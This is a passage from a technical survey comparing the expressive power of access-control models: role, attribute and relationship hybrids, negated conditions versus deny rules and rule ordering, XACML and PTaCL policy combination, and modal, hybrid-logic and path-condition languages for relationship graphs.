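Suppose the labels are public, internal and confidential, and Ana's agent runs with confidentialR and confidentialW. It can read document 17, which is internal, because confidentialR inherits the permissions of internalR. It can't write to the document, because internalW is senior to confidentialW. If sessions did not need matching read and write roles, the agent could combine confidentialR with publicW and copy confidential text into a public file. As in ABACα, preventing this depends on a rule about what a user may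 activate.

Discretionary control requires a more complex construction, with administrative roles that let owners grant and revoke access. There may be very many of these roles, because every object can have a different owner. *How to do Discretionary Access Control Using Roles* (Sandhu and Munawer, 1998) gave an earlier construction, and the 2000 paper covers several variants.

Tripunitara and Li object that such simulations meet only the weak test of the implementation paradigm. This objection matters most for discretionary control, where users keep changing one another's permissions, and less for mandatory control with fixed labels, because little changes there except which sessions are open. Osborn and colleagues prove that their construction obeys the read and write rules when labels are fixed.

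Attributes have an advantage over roles in changing a document's owner, the case ARBAC97 could not handle. In ABACα the creator of a document is a single atomic value, so replacing Ana with Ben takes one step and the document always has exactly one owner. The 2012 configuration allows that step. This does not amount to a state-matching reduction, but the argument against ARBAC97 does not apply to ABACα.

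### Three ways to combine roles and attributes

Plain RBAC can already give any set of users any set of permissions at a given moment, if necessary by creating a separate role for each user. A hybrid can add expressive power only if its access decisions depend on something outside the role tables, such as the time of day, or change when an attribute changes, without anyone editing the roles. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes three hybrids.

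In the first hybrid, attributes determine a user's roles. A front end might use Ana's job and the time to give her the analyst role only during working hours. This adds power to RBAC, because stored role assignments do not depend on the clock. But permissions still belong to roles, so comparing Ana's clearance with a document's sensitivity requires a role for each level. ABACβ covers published models of this kind, so the hybrid adds nothing to a rich attribute model.

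The second hybrid treats a role as another attribute, with no permissions of its own. This is ABAC with an attribute named "role", so it is more expressive than RBAC but no more expressive than ABAC. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it quickly loses RBAC's administrative simplicity. An administrator may have to run a large set of rules to find out what one employee can do.

In the third, a user's roles set the maximum permissions and attributes can only reduce them. Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan, in *RABAC*, give the first formal model. If P(s) is the set of permissions from the roles active in session s, the rule is:

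```
may(s, a, o)  iff  (a, o) ∈ P(s), and every filter that applies to o is true for (s, a, o)
```

The object's attributes determine which filters apply. In the paper's hospital example, doctors may read only their own patients' records. Enforcing this in standard RBAC takes a separate doctor role for each patient, while RABAC uses one doctor role and the filter recordof(o) ∈ doctorof(user(s)). When a doctor takes on a patient, the access decision changes as soon as someone updates the doctor's attribute. RABAC is therefore more flexible than RBAC, but ABACβ covers RABAC.

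Its main benefit over ABAC is easier administration. If Ana starts her agent with only the analyst role active, an administrator can list everything the agent might be allowed to do in that session without evaluating any filters. The drawback is that filters cannot grant a permission that the role lacks.

Kuhn and colleagues give an example with ten yes-or-no attributes, four that rarely change and six that change often. Using only roles or only rules could require up to 1,024 of them. Using roles for the stable attributes and rules for the others reduces this to at most 16 roles and 64 rules, but only works when the two groups of attributes can be checked separately. For example, if analysts may send files only during office hours and auditors only outside them, both roles need the permission and the time rules have to allow both periods. Analysts could then also send files at night. To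 prevent this, the rules would have to refer to roles as well as time.

### Combining roles with relationships

Rizvi and Fong (2016), in *Interoperability of Relationship- and Role-Based Access Control*, start from a medical records system in which a request had to pass both a role check and a relationship check. They wanted the two to interact. For example, a family doctor, who has that status only in relation to particular patients, should inherit the permissions of the ordinary role of general practitioner.

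Rizvi and Fong's model uses groups whose membership the system works out for each request. One group might contain everyone with a "family doctor" edge from the patient who owns the record, and another might contain every general practitioner by role. Each group maps to a bundle of privileges, and the bundles form a hierarchy. To reproduce RBAC, Rizvi and Fong create one group and one bundle for each role and copy the role hierarchy. This static embedding covers role assignments and permissions, but not sessions or changes of state.

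They also add two kinds of constraint. One prevents a person from using two particular groups, such as specialist and family doctor, to justify the same request. The other makes one group a precondition for another, so that only a doctor can act as an intern's supervisor. The system allows a request if some set of the person's groups satisfies the constraints and supplies the required privileges.

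Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete because of the exclusions between groups, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Rizvi and Fong still found the checks practical in simulations with up to 200 groups and a graph of 1.6 million nodes and 32 million relationships. Evaluating the relationships took more work than finding a valid set of groups.

This hybrid can express more than plain RBAC because its access decisions can change with the relationship graph. But its constraints mainly make policies shorter and easier to maintain. Without them, an administrator could in principle define one large group for each operation, with a membership condition that lists every acceptable combination of the original groups.

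### Formulas and lists of pairs

ABACα and ABACβ express policies as formulas. Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan, in *Label-Based Access Control*, study the alternative, which is to list the permitted combinations of values. In their model, LaBAC, users and objects each have one set-valued attribute, called a label. The policy for an action is a set of pairs:

```
may(s, a, o)  iff  (x, y) ∈ Policy_a for some active label x of s and some label y of o
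```

The labels can form hierarchies, so one listed pair can imply others. Suppose managers are senior to employees and "protected" is senior to "public". The pair (employee, protected) then lets both employees and managers read both protected and public documents, so it stands for four pairs.

Whether a policy uses formulas or pairs affects how easily an administrator can review it. Finding attribute values that satisfy a formula is NP-complete in propositional logic and undecidable in first-order logic. Reviewing a list of pairs takes polynomial time in the length of the list, but the list may be exponentially longer than an equivalent formula. Deciding a single tool call with an ABACα rule is easier than reviewing the policy, because the system only has to insert the known values and evaluate the result.

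LaBAC can reproduce roles and mandatory control even with only one label attribute for users and one for objects. For roles, the user labels are the roles, and each object label combines a role with an operation. For mandatory control, Biswas and colleagues give objects a second, inverted copy of the security levels for writing, much like the reversed write roles of Osborn and colleagues. A session may activate only one level and can't change it afterwards, so this version avoids the gap in ABACα.

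Biswas and colleagues also translate LaBAC to and from a form of RBAC with separate hierarchies for groups of users and groups of permissions. They describe the two as equivalent under state-matching reduction, but their translation omits sessions and they do not give the proof in full.

LaBAC's simple rule also limits what it can express directly. One matching pair is enough to allow a request, so activating another label can never take access away. LaBAC therefore cannot directly express a policy that lets managers approve loans unless they are also directors. An administrator would have to create a label for managers who are not directors and keep it up to date.

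## How much do negated conditions, deny rules and rule order add?

LaBAC could not let managers approve loans "unless they are also directors", because an extra label can only add access. Designers usually fix this in one of three ways, each of which can express the loan policy. They can let a rule test that a condition is false, as in "permit managers who are not directors". They can add deny rules, so that "deny directors" takes priority over "permit managers". Or they can order the rules and use the first applicable one, with "deny directors" placed before "permit managers".

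*On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations* (Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran, 2022) surveyed published models and found that some offer negated conditions, some offer deny rules and some offer both, apparently without a principle behind the choice. These three options are not equally powerful.

### Policies as sets of minterms

Masoumzadeh and colleagues compare negated conditions, deny rules and rule order in a framework that treats every condition as a black box, so the comparison covers both attribute and relationship rules. Each rule lists conditions that must all hold and gives a decision, permit or deny. A rule with no conditions applies to every request. Allowing "or" inside a rule would add no expressive power, because a policy author can split such a rule in two.

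A minterm assigns true or false to every condition. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ minterms, and every request matches exactly one of them. The meaning of a policy is the set of minterms it permits. In this static comparison, two policies with the same set are equivalent, however different their rules look.

Take three conditions on a call to send_file:

- **d**: the recipient's domain is on the approved list.
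- **c**: the document is confidential.
- **s**: a manager has signed off this call.

Suppose the firm allows a call if a manager has signed off on it, or if the domain is approved and the document is not confidential. We can represent each of the eight minterms by the set of conditions that are true in it. These sets form a lattice with four levels, where each level up has one more true condition.

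```
top                     {d, c, s} permit
two true     {d, c} refuse   {d, s} permit   {c, s} permit
one true     {d} permit      {c} refuse      {s} permit
bottom                  { } refuse
```

### Six models and what they can express

**Negated conditions.** The first model has only permit rules, whose conditions can be negated, and it refuses any request that no rule permits. It can express every policy, because a policy writer can add one rule for each permitted minterm (a combination that sets every condition to true or false). The file policy needs only two rules: permit s, and permit d ∧ ¬c.

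The other five models have permit and deny rules but no negated conditions. In these models, a rule that applies to one minterm also applies to every minterm above it, because making more conditions true cannot stop the rule from applying.

The **first-applicable-rule, default-deny** model can also express every policy. A policy writer can give each minterm one rule that lists only its true conditions, and order the rules from the top of the lattice down. Every rule before the one for a request's minterm requires a condition that is false for that request, so the first rule that applies is the one written for its minterm. For the file policy, three rules are enough: permit s, deny c, permit d, in that order.

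Under **default deny with deny-overrides**, a single applicable deny rule overrides any number of permit rules. This model expresses exactly the convex sets. A set of minterms is convex if, whenever it contains two minterms with one below the other, it also contains every minterm between them.

The file policy is not convex, because it permits {d}, refuses {d, c} and permits {d, c, s}. Some permit rule must apply to {d}, and that rule also applies to {d, c}, so refusing {d, c} requires a deny rule. But the deny rule also applies to {d, c, s}, where it overrides the manager's approval. Deny-overrides can therefore express exceptions to a permission, but not always exceptions to those exceptions.

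But permit and deny rules together can express any convex set. The permit rules cover the set and every minterm above it, and the deny rules remove every minterm that is neither in the set nor below a member of it.

**Default permit with permit-overrides** is the mirror image and expresses exactly the co-convex sets, those whose refused minterms form a convex set. It can't express the file policy either, because that policy refuses { } and {d, c} but permits {d}, which lies between them.

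Under **default deny with permit-overrides**, deny rules have no effect, since they can only refuse requests that the default would refuse anyway. The model expresses exactly the upward-closed sets of minterms, meaning that a policy that permits a minterm also permits every minterm above it. LaBAC's policies are upward-closed when the conditions are the labels that a session activates.

**Default permit, deny-overrides.** Now the permit rules have no effect, and the model expresses exactly the downward-closed sets.

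With three conditions there are 2⁸ = 256 possible policies, which gives a sense of the differences:

| Model | Sets it can express | Policies out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Negated conditions, permit rules only | all | 256 |
| First applicable rule, default deny | all | 256 |
| Default deny, deny-overrides | convex | 101 |
| Default permit, permit-overrides | co-convex | 101 |
| Default deny, permit-overrides | upward-closed | 20 |
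| Default permit, deny-overrides | downward-closed | 20 |

The last four models together cover 164 of the 256. The file policy is one of the 92 that none of them can express.

### Conditions that exclude each other

These theorems assume that every minterm can occur, which is often false for real attributes. *Towards a Theory for Semantics and Expressiveness Analysis of Rule-Based Access Control* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer) gives a university policy with the same structure as the file policy. Students may see all coursework for courses they are taking now, but only unrestricted coursework for courses they took before. The policy is not convex, so deny-overrides cannot express it.

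The proof depends on a student who took the course before and is now enrolled in it again. If the university doesn't allow retakes, three rules are enough: permit current students, permit past students, and deny past students restricted coursework.

The difference between the models can disappear when every attribute has exactly one value and the language has a condition for each possible value, such as "sensitivity = public", "sensitivity = internal" and "sensitivity = confidential". Exactly one condition per attribute is then true, so no minterm that can occur lies above another. Permit rules alone can therefore express every policy on the requests that can arise, though "not confidential" takes two rules, one for public documents and one for internal ones.

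A policy author can get around a missing "not" by adding the opposite of a condition as a new condition. If the firm also stores "no manager has signed off" as a fact u, deny-overrides can express the file policy with permit s, permit d and deny c ∧ u. A language that has both ≤ and > for comparing security levels already contains such pairs of opposites. Path conditions are less likely to come in pairs, because the opposite of "one of Ana's teams owns the folder" is the absence of a path in the graph. So lacking negation probably limits relationship rules more than attribute rules.

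The framework also assumes that every condition is either true or false. If a document's label is missing and the system treats "confidential" as false, the policy d ∧ ¬c permits the call. In an upward-closed policy, wrongly treating a condition as false can only cause a refusal.

### Converting a policy from one model to another

A particular policy may fit a weaker model even if that model can't express every policy. A firm that moves from negated conditions to deny-overrides needs to know whether its policy is convex. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding this is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same holds for checking whether a policy fits any of the other three weaker models, and for policies that start as first-applicable rules.

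It is easy to check a proof that a policy is not convex. It consists of three minterms, one above the other, where the policy permits the lowest and highest but refuses the middle one. To prove hardness, Masoumzadeh and colleagues start from a known co-NP-complete problem: does a formula Ψ, made of conjunctions joined by "or", come out true under every assignment? They take two new conditions x and y that don't appear in Ψ and build this policy:

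```
permit if x ∧ y
permit if ¬x ∧ ¬y
permit if Ψ
```

If Ψ is always true, the policy permits every request, so it is convex. Otherwise, some assignment makes Ψ false, and we can hold it fixed while varying only x and y. The policy then permits the request when both are false, refuses it when only x is true, and permits it when both are true, so it is not convex. A fast test for convertibility would therefore also quickly determine whether Ψ is always true.

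This is a worst-case result. *Converting Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Ruiz, Narendran and colleagues, 2024) uses SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, for the conversion from negated conditions to deny-overrides. According to Masoumzadeh and colleagues, this still gives an answer in reasonable time in practice.

Deciding whether a policy can be converted from one of the four weaker models to another takes only polynomial time, because it is enough to check the top or bottom of the lattice and whether the policy is trivial. For instance, a deny-overrides policy can be converted to permit rules alone if it has no deny rules, or if its deny rules cancel every permit rule so that it permits nothing.

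These tests also assume that all minterms can occur. Take the rules "permit public documents" and "deny confidential documents". The test result is that conversion is impossible, because the deny rule would block a document that is both public and confidential. But no such document exists, so the firm can delete the deny rule without changing any real decision. A negative result is therefore final only after someone has checked which combinations can occur.

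### What happens when the rules change

Iyer and colleagues compare negated conditions with deny rules dynamically, using Tripunitara and Li's state-matching reductions with access requests as the queries. They conclude that negated conditions are strictly more expressive. Their 2022 paper considers only deny-overrides and permit-overrides, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem that deny rules with first-applicable ordering can express everything.

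Their counterexample permits a request when exactly one of three conditions holds, or when all three do. Neither the permitted set nor the refused set is convex, so none of the deny-rule policies they consider can match it. If a state has no equivalent in the other scheme, no sequence of changes can produce one, so the static result settles this half of the comparison.

The other half needs more care because reproducing deny-overrides with negated conditions means including the negation of every deny rule in every permit rule. Adding one deny rule therefore means rewriting all the permit rules. Suppose the policy has two rules, permit s and permit d, and an administrator adds deny c. The negated version must then use s ∧ ¬c and d ∧ ¬c. If the administrator rewrites d first, the policy is temporarily "s, or d ∧ ¬c". This is the file policy, which deny-overrides can't express, so the intermediate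 state would have no counterpart and the reduction would fail.

Iyer and colleagues avoid this by deleting all the old permit rules before adding the new ones. Until the new rules are in place, the system refuses some legitimate requests. If the deny rule has several conditions, negating it also splits each permit rule into several, and the proof then works only if the administrator adds these as a group. The result therefore applies to a scheme with negated conditions whose administrators change the rules in this way.

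### Combining whole policies

All six models are flat, with one list of rules and one method of resolving conflicts. XACML, a standard attribute-based language, lets authors nest policies and choose a combining algorithm at each level. Crampton and Williams, in *On Completeness in Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, show that nesting can replace ordering. For any two rules r and r′:

```
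r first-applicable r′  =  r permit-overrides (r deny-overrides r′)
```

The file policy becomes two nested policies. The inner one uses deny-overrides with the rules "permit d" and "deny c", and the outer one uses permit-overrides to combine the inner policy with the rule "permit s". Neither algorithm can express this policy in a flat list without negation, but the two together can express every policy.

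XACML's method of combining decisions is incomplete in a different way. A sub-policy can return allow, deny or "not applicable". A set of operators is functionally complete if policy writers can use it to build every possible table from the sub-policies' decisions to a combined decision. Crampton and Williams prove that XACML's standard algorithms are not functionally complete. No combination of them returns "not applicable" whenever either of two sub-policies does, and none swaps allow and deny.

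This matters to anyone combining finished policies from different owners, such as the firm and its partner. It doesn't limit which requests a single author who writes all the rules from scratch can allow. XACML also accepts custom algorithms, but adding one does not by itself make the set complete.

PTaCL, a research language, is functionally complete, meaning that its three operators can express any decision table. The operators are a form of "and", a swap of allow and deny, and a conversion of "not applicable" to deny. Policy writers still have to work out how to combine them to get the table they want, so Crampton and Williams propose a variant, PTaCL(E), that is also canonically complete. With this variant, writers can derive a policy in a standard form directly from its decision table, much as one can turn a truth table into a formula.

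*Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (Crampton and Williams, 2017) extends the idea to languages with a fourth decision, "conflict". It shows that one of these, PBel, is functionally but not canonically complete, and constructs a language that is both. Crampton and Williams expected canonical completeness to reduce mistakes in policies, but their 2016 paper left that conjecture for future work.

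### Forbid rules in a language that already has negation

If rules can already contain negated conditions, deny rules don't let a language express any new policies. In Cedar, for example, extra negated conditions in the "permit" rules can always replace a "forbid" rule. *Enhancing Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Negative Rule Mining* (Demirkiran and Masoumzadeh, 2025) argues that many situations require explicit negative rules to capture exceptions. That is true of relationship languages without negation, but in those with negation, the reasons for having such rules are practical.

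Deny rules can make a policy much shorter. Suppose a policy has one permit rule and ten deny rules, and each deny rule has two conditions that appear nowhere else. Replacing the deny rules with negated conditions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 permit rules if each rule can only be a plain conjunction. A language that can negate a whole group of conditions inside one rule avoids this growth.

Readability is another possible reason to use deny rules. Ruiz and colleagues write that they are often easier to understand in large policies. Iyer and colleagues find this plausible but call for studies of how administrators work with policies.

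The most important practical reason for deny rules may be that several people edit the same policy. Suppose the firm wants no agent to send files to an unapproved domain. With deny-overrides, one forbid rule guarantees this while it stays in place, whatever permit rules other teams add. With permit rules alone, every team has to include the condition that the domain is approved, and a single omission allows agents to send files to unapproved domains.

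## Which patterns in a graph of relationships can a policy require?

Relationship languages differ in what a single condition can test, as well as in how their rules combine conditions. For example, P3 requires a path from Ana to document 17 whose length depends on how deeply the document's folder is nested, and some well-known languages cannot express that.

This small graph, in which each line is one edge, extends the running example:

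```
Ana      --member-->    Sales
Sales    --owns-->      Clients
Clients  --contains-->  Bids
Bids     --contains-->  Drafts
Drafts   --contains-->  document 17
Ben      --friend-->    Cara
Cara     --friend-->    Ana
```

Friendship is mutual, so there are also friend edges from Cara to Ben and from Ana to Cara. Ben owns a calendar that he wants to share with people he is connected to.

### Following edges from the owner

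Fong's 2011 model came with a policy language based on modal logic, which describes a graph from the viewpoint of one node at a time. Evaluation starts at the owner of the resource and moves along edges. A formula can contain the following parts:

```
⊤        always true
a        the current node is the person asking
¬φ       φ is false at the current node
φ ∨ ψ    φ or ψ is true at the current node
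⟨i⟩φ     some edge labelled i leads to a node where φ is true
```

"And" (∧) can be built from these, and so can [i]φ, which means that every edge labelled i leads to a node where φ is true.

The policy "friend of a friend of the owner" is written ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a. When Ana asks for Ben's calendar, evaluation starts at Ben and moves to Cara and then to Ana, where a is true, so the system allows the request. The formula requires exactly two steps, so the system would refuse the same request from Cara. To admit both Ana and Cara, Ben can use ⟨friend⟩(a ∨ ⟨friend⟩a).

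Formulas can also test the nodes along the way. One of Fong's examples grants access to an unmarried sibling: ⟨sibling⟩(a ∧ [spouse]⊥). The symbol ⊥ means "false", so [spouse]⊥ is true only at a node with no spouse edge. A formula with operators nested n deep can only test nodes within n steps of the owner.

### What modal logic cannot count

Fong and Siahaan (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control Policies and Their Policy Languages*, asked whether this language could express all the policies that ReBAC is meant for. They focused on relational policies, which meet two requirements. First, the decision must depend only on the shape of the graph, so it stays the same if everyone swaps names. Second, the decision must be local, meaning that adding people or relationships can change it only if at least one new edge is connected, through some chain, to both the owner and the person requesting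 access. "Friend of a friend" is relational, but "anyone with at least 100 friends" isn't local, because a stranger could gain access by making friends in a part of the graph that isn't connected to the owner.

The modal language is incomplete. Suppose Ben wants to admit people with whom he has at least two friends in common. Writing ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a twice and joining the copies with "and" doesn't enforce this, because a single common friend, such as Cara, can satisfy both copies.

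No other formula works either. If we add a fourth person, Dev, who is friends with both Ben and Ana, the policy should admit Ana, whereas in the original graph it should refuse her. But we can match Ben with Ben, Ana with Ana, and the original Cara with both Cara and Dev. Every step along a friend edge in one graph then has a matching step in the other, so logicians call the graphs bisimilar. Evaluating a modal formula involves only following edges and testing the nodes reached, so the result is the same in both graphs.

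The language also can't require the owner and the person asking to belong to a group of three mutual friends, because it can't check whether a path has returned to an earlier node. Fong and Siahaan therefore add two operators. One names the current node, so that a later part of the formula can recognize it. The other, φ ⊗ ψ, requires φ and ψ to hold through separate sets of intermediaries. Two common friends then becomes:

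```
(⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a) ⊗ (⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a)
```

The extended language can express every finitary relational policy. A policy is finitary if it can be written as a finite list of small graphs, each with one node marked as the owner and one as the person asking. The policy grants access whenever at least one of these graphs occurs in the real one. The proof turns each small graph into a formula that follows edges from the owner, names every node it reaches and checks the remaining edges against those names. Joining these formulas with "or" gives the policy.

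Fong and Siahaan give "the owner and the person asking are connected" as an example of a policy that is not finitary, because it would need a separate small graph for every possible path length. P3 has the same problem because its folders can be nested to any depth.

They also prove a limit in the other direction, that every policy in the extended language depends only on the part of the graph connected to the owner and on whether the person asking is in it. A stranger therefore can't slow down a check by building an elaborate network that has no link to the owner's. Fong and Siahaan left open exactly which policies between these two limits the language can express.

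### Naming nodes with hybrid logic

The operator ⊗ takes a lot of computation to evaluate, because a direct check has to consider every way of dividing the other people into two groups. With 30 other people, there are about a billion ways. Bruns, Fong, Siahaan and Huth proposed hybrid logic as an alternative in 2012. It adds names to modal logic, where ↓y names the current node y and @y jumps back to that node. The names own and req always refer to the owner and the person asking.

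Leaving aside the clauses that admit the owner and direct friends, the policy for two common friends is:

```
@own ⟨friend⟩ ↓y ( ⟨friend⟩req  ∧  @own ⟨friend⟩( ¬y ∧ ⟨friend⟩req ) )
```

The system starts at Ben, moves to Cara, names her y and confirms that she is a friend of Ana. It then jumps back to Ben and looks for a friend of his, other than y, who is also a friend of Ana. The original graph has none, so the system refuses the request. With Dev in the graph, it allows the request. With more names like y, a policy can require any fixed number of common friends.

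Bruns, Fong and colleagues write that evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the graph and the formula, if each node stores the results of the subformulas already checked there. This needs a qualification when a formula uses ↓, because a stored result may then depend on which node a name refers to. At Cara, for example, "¬y ∧ ⟨friend⟩req" is false when y refers to Cara but true when y refers to Dev. A policy with k such names may therefore need a separate result for every combination of k nodes. With one or two names, evaluation still takes far less computation than trying every division of the graph.

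The way an author writes a policy can also affect how much work the system does to check it. Suppose a policy admits Ben's friends and their friends, and Ana requests access. The system could visit every friend of each of Ben's friends to look for Ana. It could instead check whether any of Ben's friends is Ana or a friend of Ana, which gives the same answer but explores only Ben's own friends.

Expressive languages also make subtle mistakes possible. Bruns and colleagues describe an English teacher who had to resign because students who were friends of her friends could see a picture of her. Their example policy admits the owner's friends who are teachers and those teachers' friends, but a teacher's students can't qualify through that teacher. They point out that this still lets some students in. A student of one teacher friend can qualify through another who doesn't teach them, because ⟨friend⟩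 needs only one suitable friend. To exclude all such students, the policy needs a separate condition that none of the owner's teacher friends teaches the person requesting access.

Another trap is the formula @own [child]req, which admits an owner's only child but also admits everyone if the owner has no children. The birth of a child then takes access away from strangers. Bruns and colleagues provide typing rules that a program can use to check whether a formula is relational. The rules reject this formula, but accept it with the added condition that the person asking must be a child of the owner.

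### Why any fixed depth is possible but "any depth" is not

A longer version of the paper by Bruns, Fong and colleagues explains that their hybrid logic corresponds to a part of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for some" and "for all". First-order logic can express a path of any fixed length by naming the nodes along it. This formula says that document 17 is exactly three levels below Clients, as it is in the example:

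```
∃x ∃y ( contains(Clients, x) ∧ contains(x, y) ∧ contains(y, document 17) )
```

A policy author can write similar formulas for one level, two levels and so on, and join them with "or". If the file system allows at most ten levels of folders, ten formulas cover every case. Without a maximum depth, this method fails because the combined formula would be infinitely long, and a formula has to be finite.

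No first-order formula can correctly check, for chains of every length, whether a document is somewhere below a given folder. Suppose one very long chain of folders leads from Clients down to document 17, and another leads from Personal down to document 18. If we cut both chains in the middle and swap their lower halves, document 17 is now under Personal, so the right answer to "is document 17 somewhere below Clients?" changes. But every folder in the middle still has one folder above it and one below it, and if the chains are long enough, the surroundings of every node look the same as before out to any distance chosen in advance. A first-order formula can only detect differences within some fixed distance, which depends on how many quantifiers ("for some" and "for all") it nests. It therefore gives the same answer before and after the swap, and one of those answers is wrong.

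This standard result in logic means that hybrid logic can't express P3 for folders of unlimited depth. Fong and Siahaan's extended language can't either, because its formulas cover only the part of the graph within a fixed number of steps of the owner.

### Path conditions

Crampton and Sellwood (2015), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, take a different approach, based on regular expressions. Their model, RPPM, allows any kind of node in the graph, including teams and folders. A path condition describes the sequence of labels on a path:

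```
r         one edge labelled r
π ; π′    a path matching π, then a path matching π′
π⁺        one or more paths matching π, one after another
π̄         a path matching π, in reverse
◇         the empty path
```

P3 becomes member ; owns ; contains⁺. The ⁺ sets no upper limit on repetitions, so the condition works at any folder depth. According to Crampton and Sellwood, an earlier language by Cheng, Park and Sandhu also used regular expressions but capped the number of repetitions. A cap is reasonable in social networks, where short chains connect most people, but not in file systems.

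Each matching rule has a required path, a forbidden path and a label that the request receives if the first path exists and the second does not. RPPM calls this label a "principal", but it works like a role that Ana holds only in relation to one resource. A second set of rules determines what each such role may do. For P3, the two rules are:

```
( member ; owns ; contains⁺ ,  no forbidden path ,  team-user )
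( team-user ,  any object ,  send_file ,  allow )
```

A policy can use a forbidden path to make an exception. In Crampton and Sellwood's university example, a PhD student who is a teaching assistant on a course may read other students' coursework for that course, unless they are also enrolled on it.

### Searching the graph and the pattern together

To check a path condition, RPPM turns it into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along a path and keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched. The automaton for P3 has four states:

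```
0 --member--> 1 --owns--> 2 --contains--> 3       3 --contains--> 3
```

State 3 is the accepting state, and its loop allows any number of further contains edges. The system searches over pairs, each made up of a node in the graph and a state of the automaton. It moves from one pair to another only when the graph has an edge whose label the automaton can read in its current state. For Ana's request, the search goes as follows:

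```
(Ana, 0) → (Sales, 1) → (Clients, 2) → (Bids, 3) → (Drafts, 3) → (document 17, 3)
```

The search has reached document 17 in the accepting state, so P3 holds. It doesn't follow Ana's friendship with Cara because the automaton can't read a friend edge in state 0. If the search marks the node-state pairs it has visited, it stops even when the graph contains cycles. With 8 nodes and 4 states, it visits at most 32 pairs.

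If a path condition has ℓ labels and t plus signs, and the graph has |V| nodes and |R| kinds of edge (counting reversed ones), Crampton and Sellwood's bound on the cost is:

```
O( (ℓ + t) · |R| · |V|² )
```

The factor |R| · |V|² is the largest number of edges the graph could have. A folder tree has only about one edge per folder or document, so the search usually takes much less work. Searching the path in reverse can reduce the work further. A search from Ana may have to go through everything her teams own, while a search from document 17 goes up through its three enclosing folders to the sales team and then looks for Ana among the members.

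Because the search doesn't depend on the action, RPPM can store the result as an extra edge from Ana to document 17 and reuse it when her agent asks to read the document rather than send it. The stored edge can become outdated when someone moves a folder.

Database researchers call this kind of search a regular path query. In *Path Conditions and Principal Matching* (2014), their first paper on the model, Crampton and Sellwood thought that attributes could encode a single edge but found it hard to see how attributes could easily encode longer chains.

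### The missing "or"

Path conditions have no "or". Crampton and Sellwood recommend writing several matching rules for the same role instead. They say that adding "or" would not make the language more expressive, which is true for a choice between whole paths but not always for a choice that can recur along a path.

Suppose a folder can hold another folder through an edge labelled contains, links or mounts, and the policy accepts any mixture of these labels at any depth. Axel Thue showed in 1906 that three symbols are enough to write arbitrarily long sequences in which no block occurs twice in a row. A path condition without "or" can match longer chains only by repeating some block, so it matches at most one of Thue's sequences. Therefore, no finite set of rules can cover all chains of these three labels without also accepting some that contain other labels.

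An administrator can get around this by adding a common label, such as "inside", to all three kinds of edge. Adding "or" to the language would also work, and the same search could handle it.

### Branches, counts and equal distances

Suppose the firm tightens P3 so that the same team must own the folder and look after the partner firm. The pattern then has to branch at a single team. If the policy required only one path from Ana to document 17 and another from Ana to the partner firm, the two paths could go through different teams.

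The basic version of RPPM can't require two paths at once. Sellwood (2017) adds this ability in *RPPM*, along with variables for nodes that several paths share. The tightened policy then needs three paths, one each from Ana, document 17 and the partner firm, all ending at the same unknown team. Each path must start at a single known node, which rules out some more complex patterns but keeps matching manageable.

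Path conditions also can't count common friends. Adding Dev to the graph creates a second route from Ben to Ana, but it has the same sequence of labels as the first. Shared variables don't help, because two variables can refer to the same person.

Hybrid logic and path conditions are therefore incomparable, meaning each can express something the other can't. The table assumes that both work on a graph that includes teams, folders and firms.

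| Pattern | Hybrid logic | Basic path conditions | Path conditions with shared nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of a friend | yes | yes | yes |
| P3, at any folder depth | only up to a fixed depth | yes | yes |
| P3, and the same team looks after the partner firm | only up to a fixed depth | no | yes |
| At least two common friends | yes | no | no |
| Equally far below the same manager | only up to a fixed depth | no | no |

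In the last pattern, two employees can share drafts if they are the same number of levels below a common manager. A path between them goes up some number of "reports to" edges and then down the same number. A finite automaton can't check that the numbers are equal. If the hierarchy has more levels than the automaton has states, climbs of two different lengths must leave it in the same state, and it then accepts the same descents after both. A recursive rule in a language such as Datalog can express the policy by going up one level at a time from both employees until it reaches the same manager.

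## Can attributes stand in for relationships, and relationships for attributes?

Researchers disagree about whether attributes can encode every relationship. Some hold that they can, so ABAC subsumes ReBAC. Fuchs (2025), in *Policy as Code, Policy as Type*, writes that RBAC subsumes access lists, ReBAC subsumes RBAC, and ABAC subsumes ReBAC. Others, including Fong, hold that chains of relationships add something that properties of single users cannot provide. Bruns, Fong and colleagues wrote that expressing relationship policies through attributes is hard even in a closed system and not feasible in distributed and open ones.

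Fong and Fuchs disagree partly because they use the word "attribute" differently. Fong had in mind properties like "is an analyst", which are true or false of one person. Fuchs also allows attributes whose value is another object, such as a child's parent, and a policy can then look up that object's own attributes. Fuchs writes policies in Agda, a language with recursion, so they can repeat a lookup as often as necessary, which many attribute languages don't allow.

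### Attributes that point to other entities

Ahmed, Sandhu and Park tried to settle the question in *Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control* (2017) by sorting attributes into types. An entity attribute returns another entity or a set of entities, while a non-entity attribute returns something else, such as an age. A structured attribute returns a tuple and counts as an entity attribute if at least one part of the tuple is an entity.

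```
owner(calendar)    = Ben                         entity attribute
friend(Ben)        = {Cara, Dev}                 entity attribute with a set as its value
clearance(Ana)     = confidential                non-entity attribute
assignedBy(Ben)    = (Bids, supervises, Cara)    structured: Cara made Ben supervisor of Bids
```

An attribute's type depends partly on the designer. If a system treats roles as entities, a user's roles are an entity attribute; otherwise they are not. An attribute has a finite domain if its range of possible values never grows. In a social network that accepts new members, the attribute "friend" has an unbounded domain.

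Ahmed and colleagues assume that all non-entity attributes, including time and location, have finite domains, and that the system never reuses an entity's name. In a chain of lookups, every lookup except the last must return entities. A policy can use clearance(owner(calendar)), because the calendar's owner, Ben, is an entity, but it can't look up the owner of a clearance.

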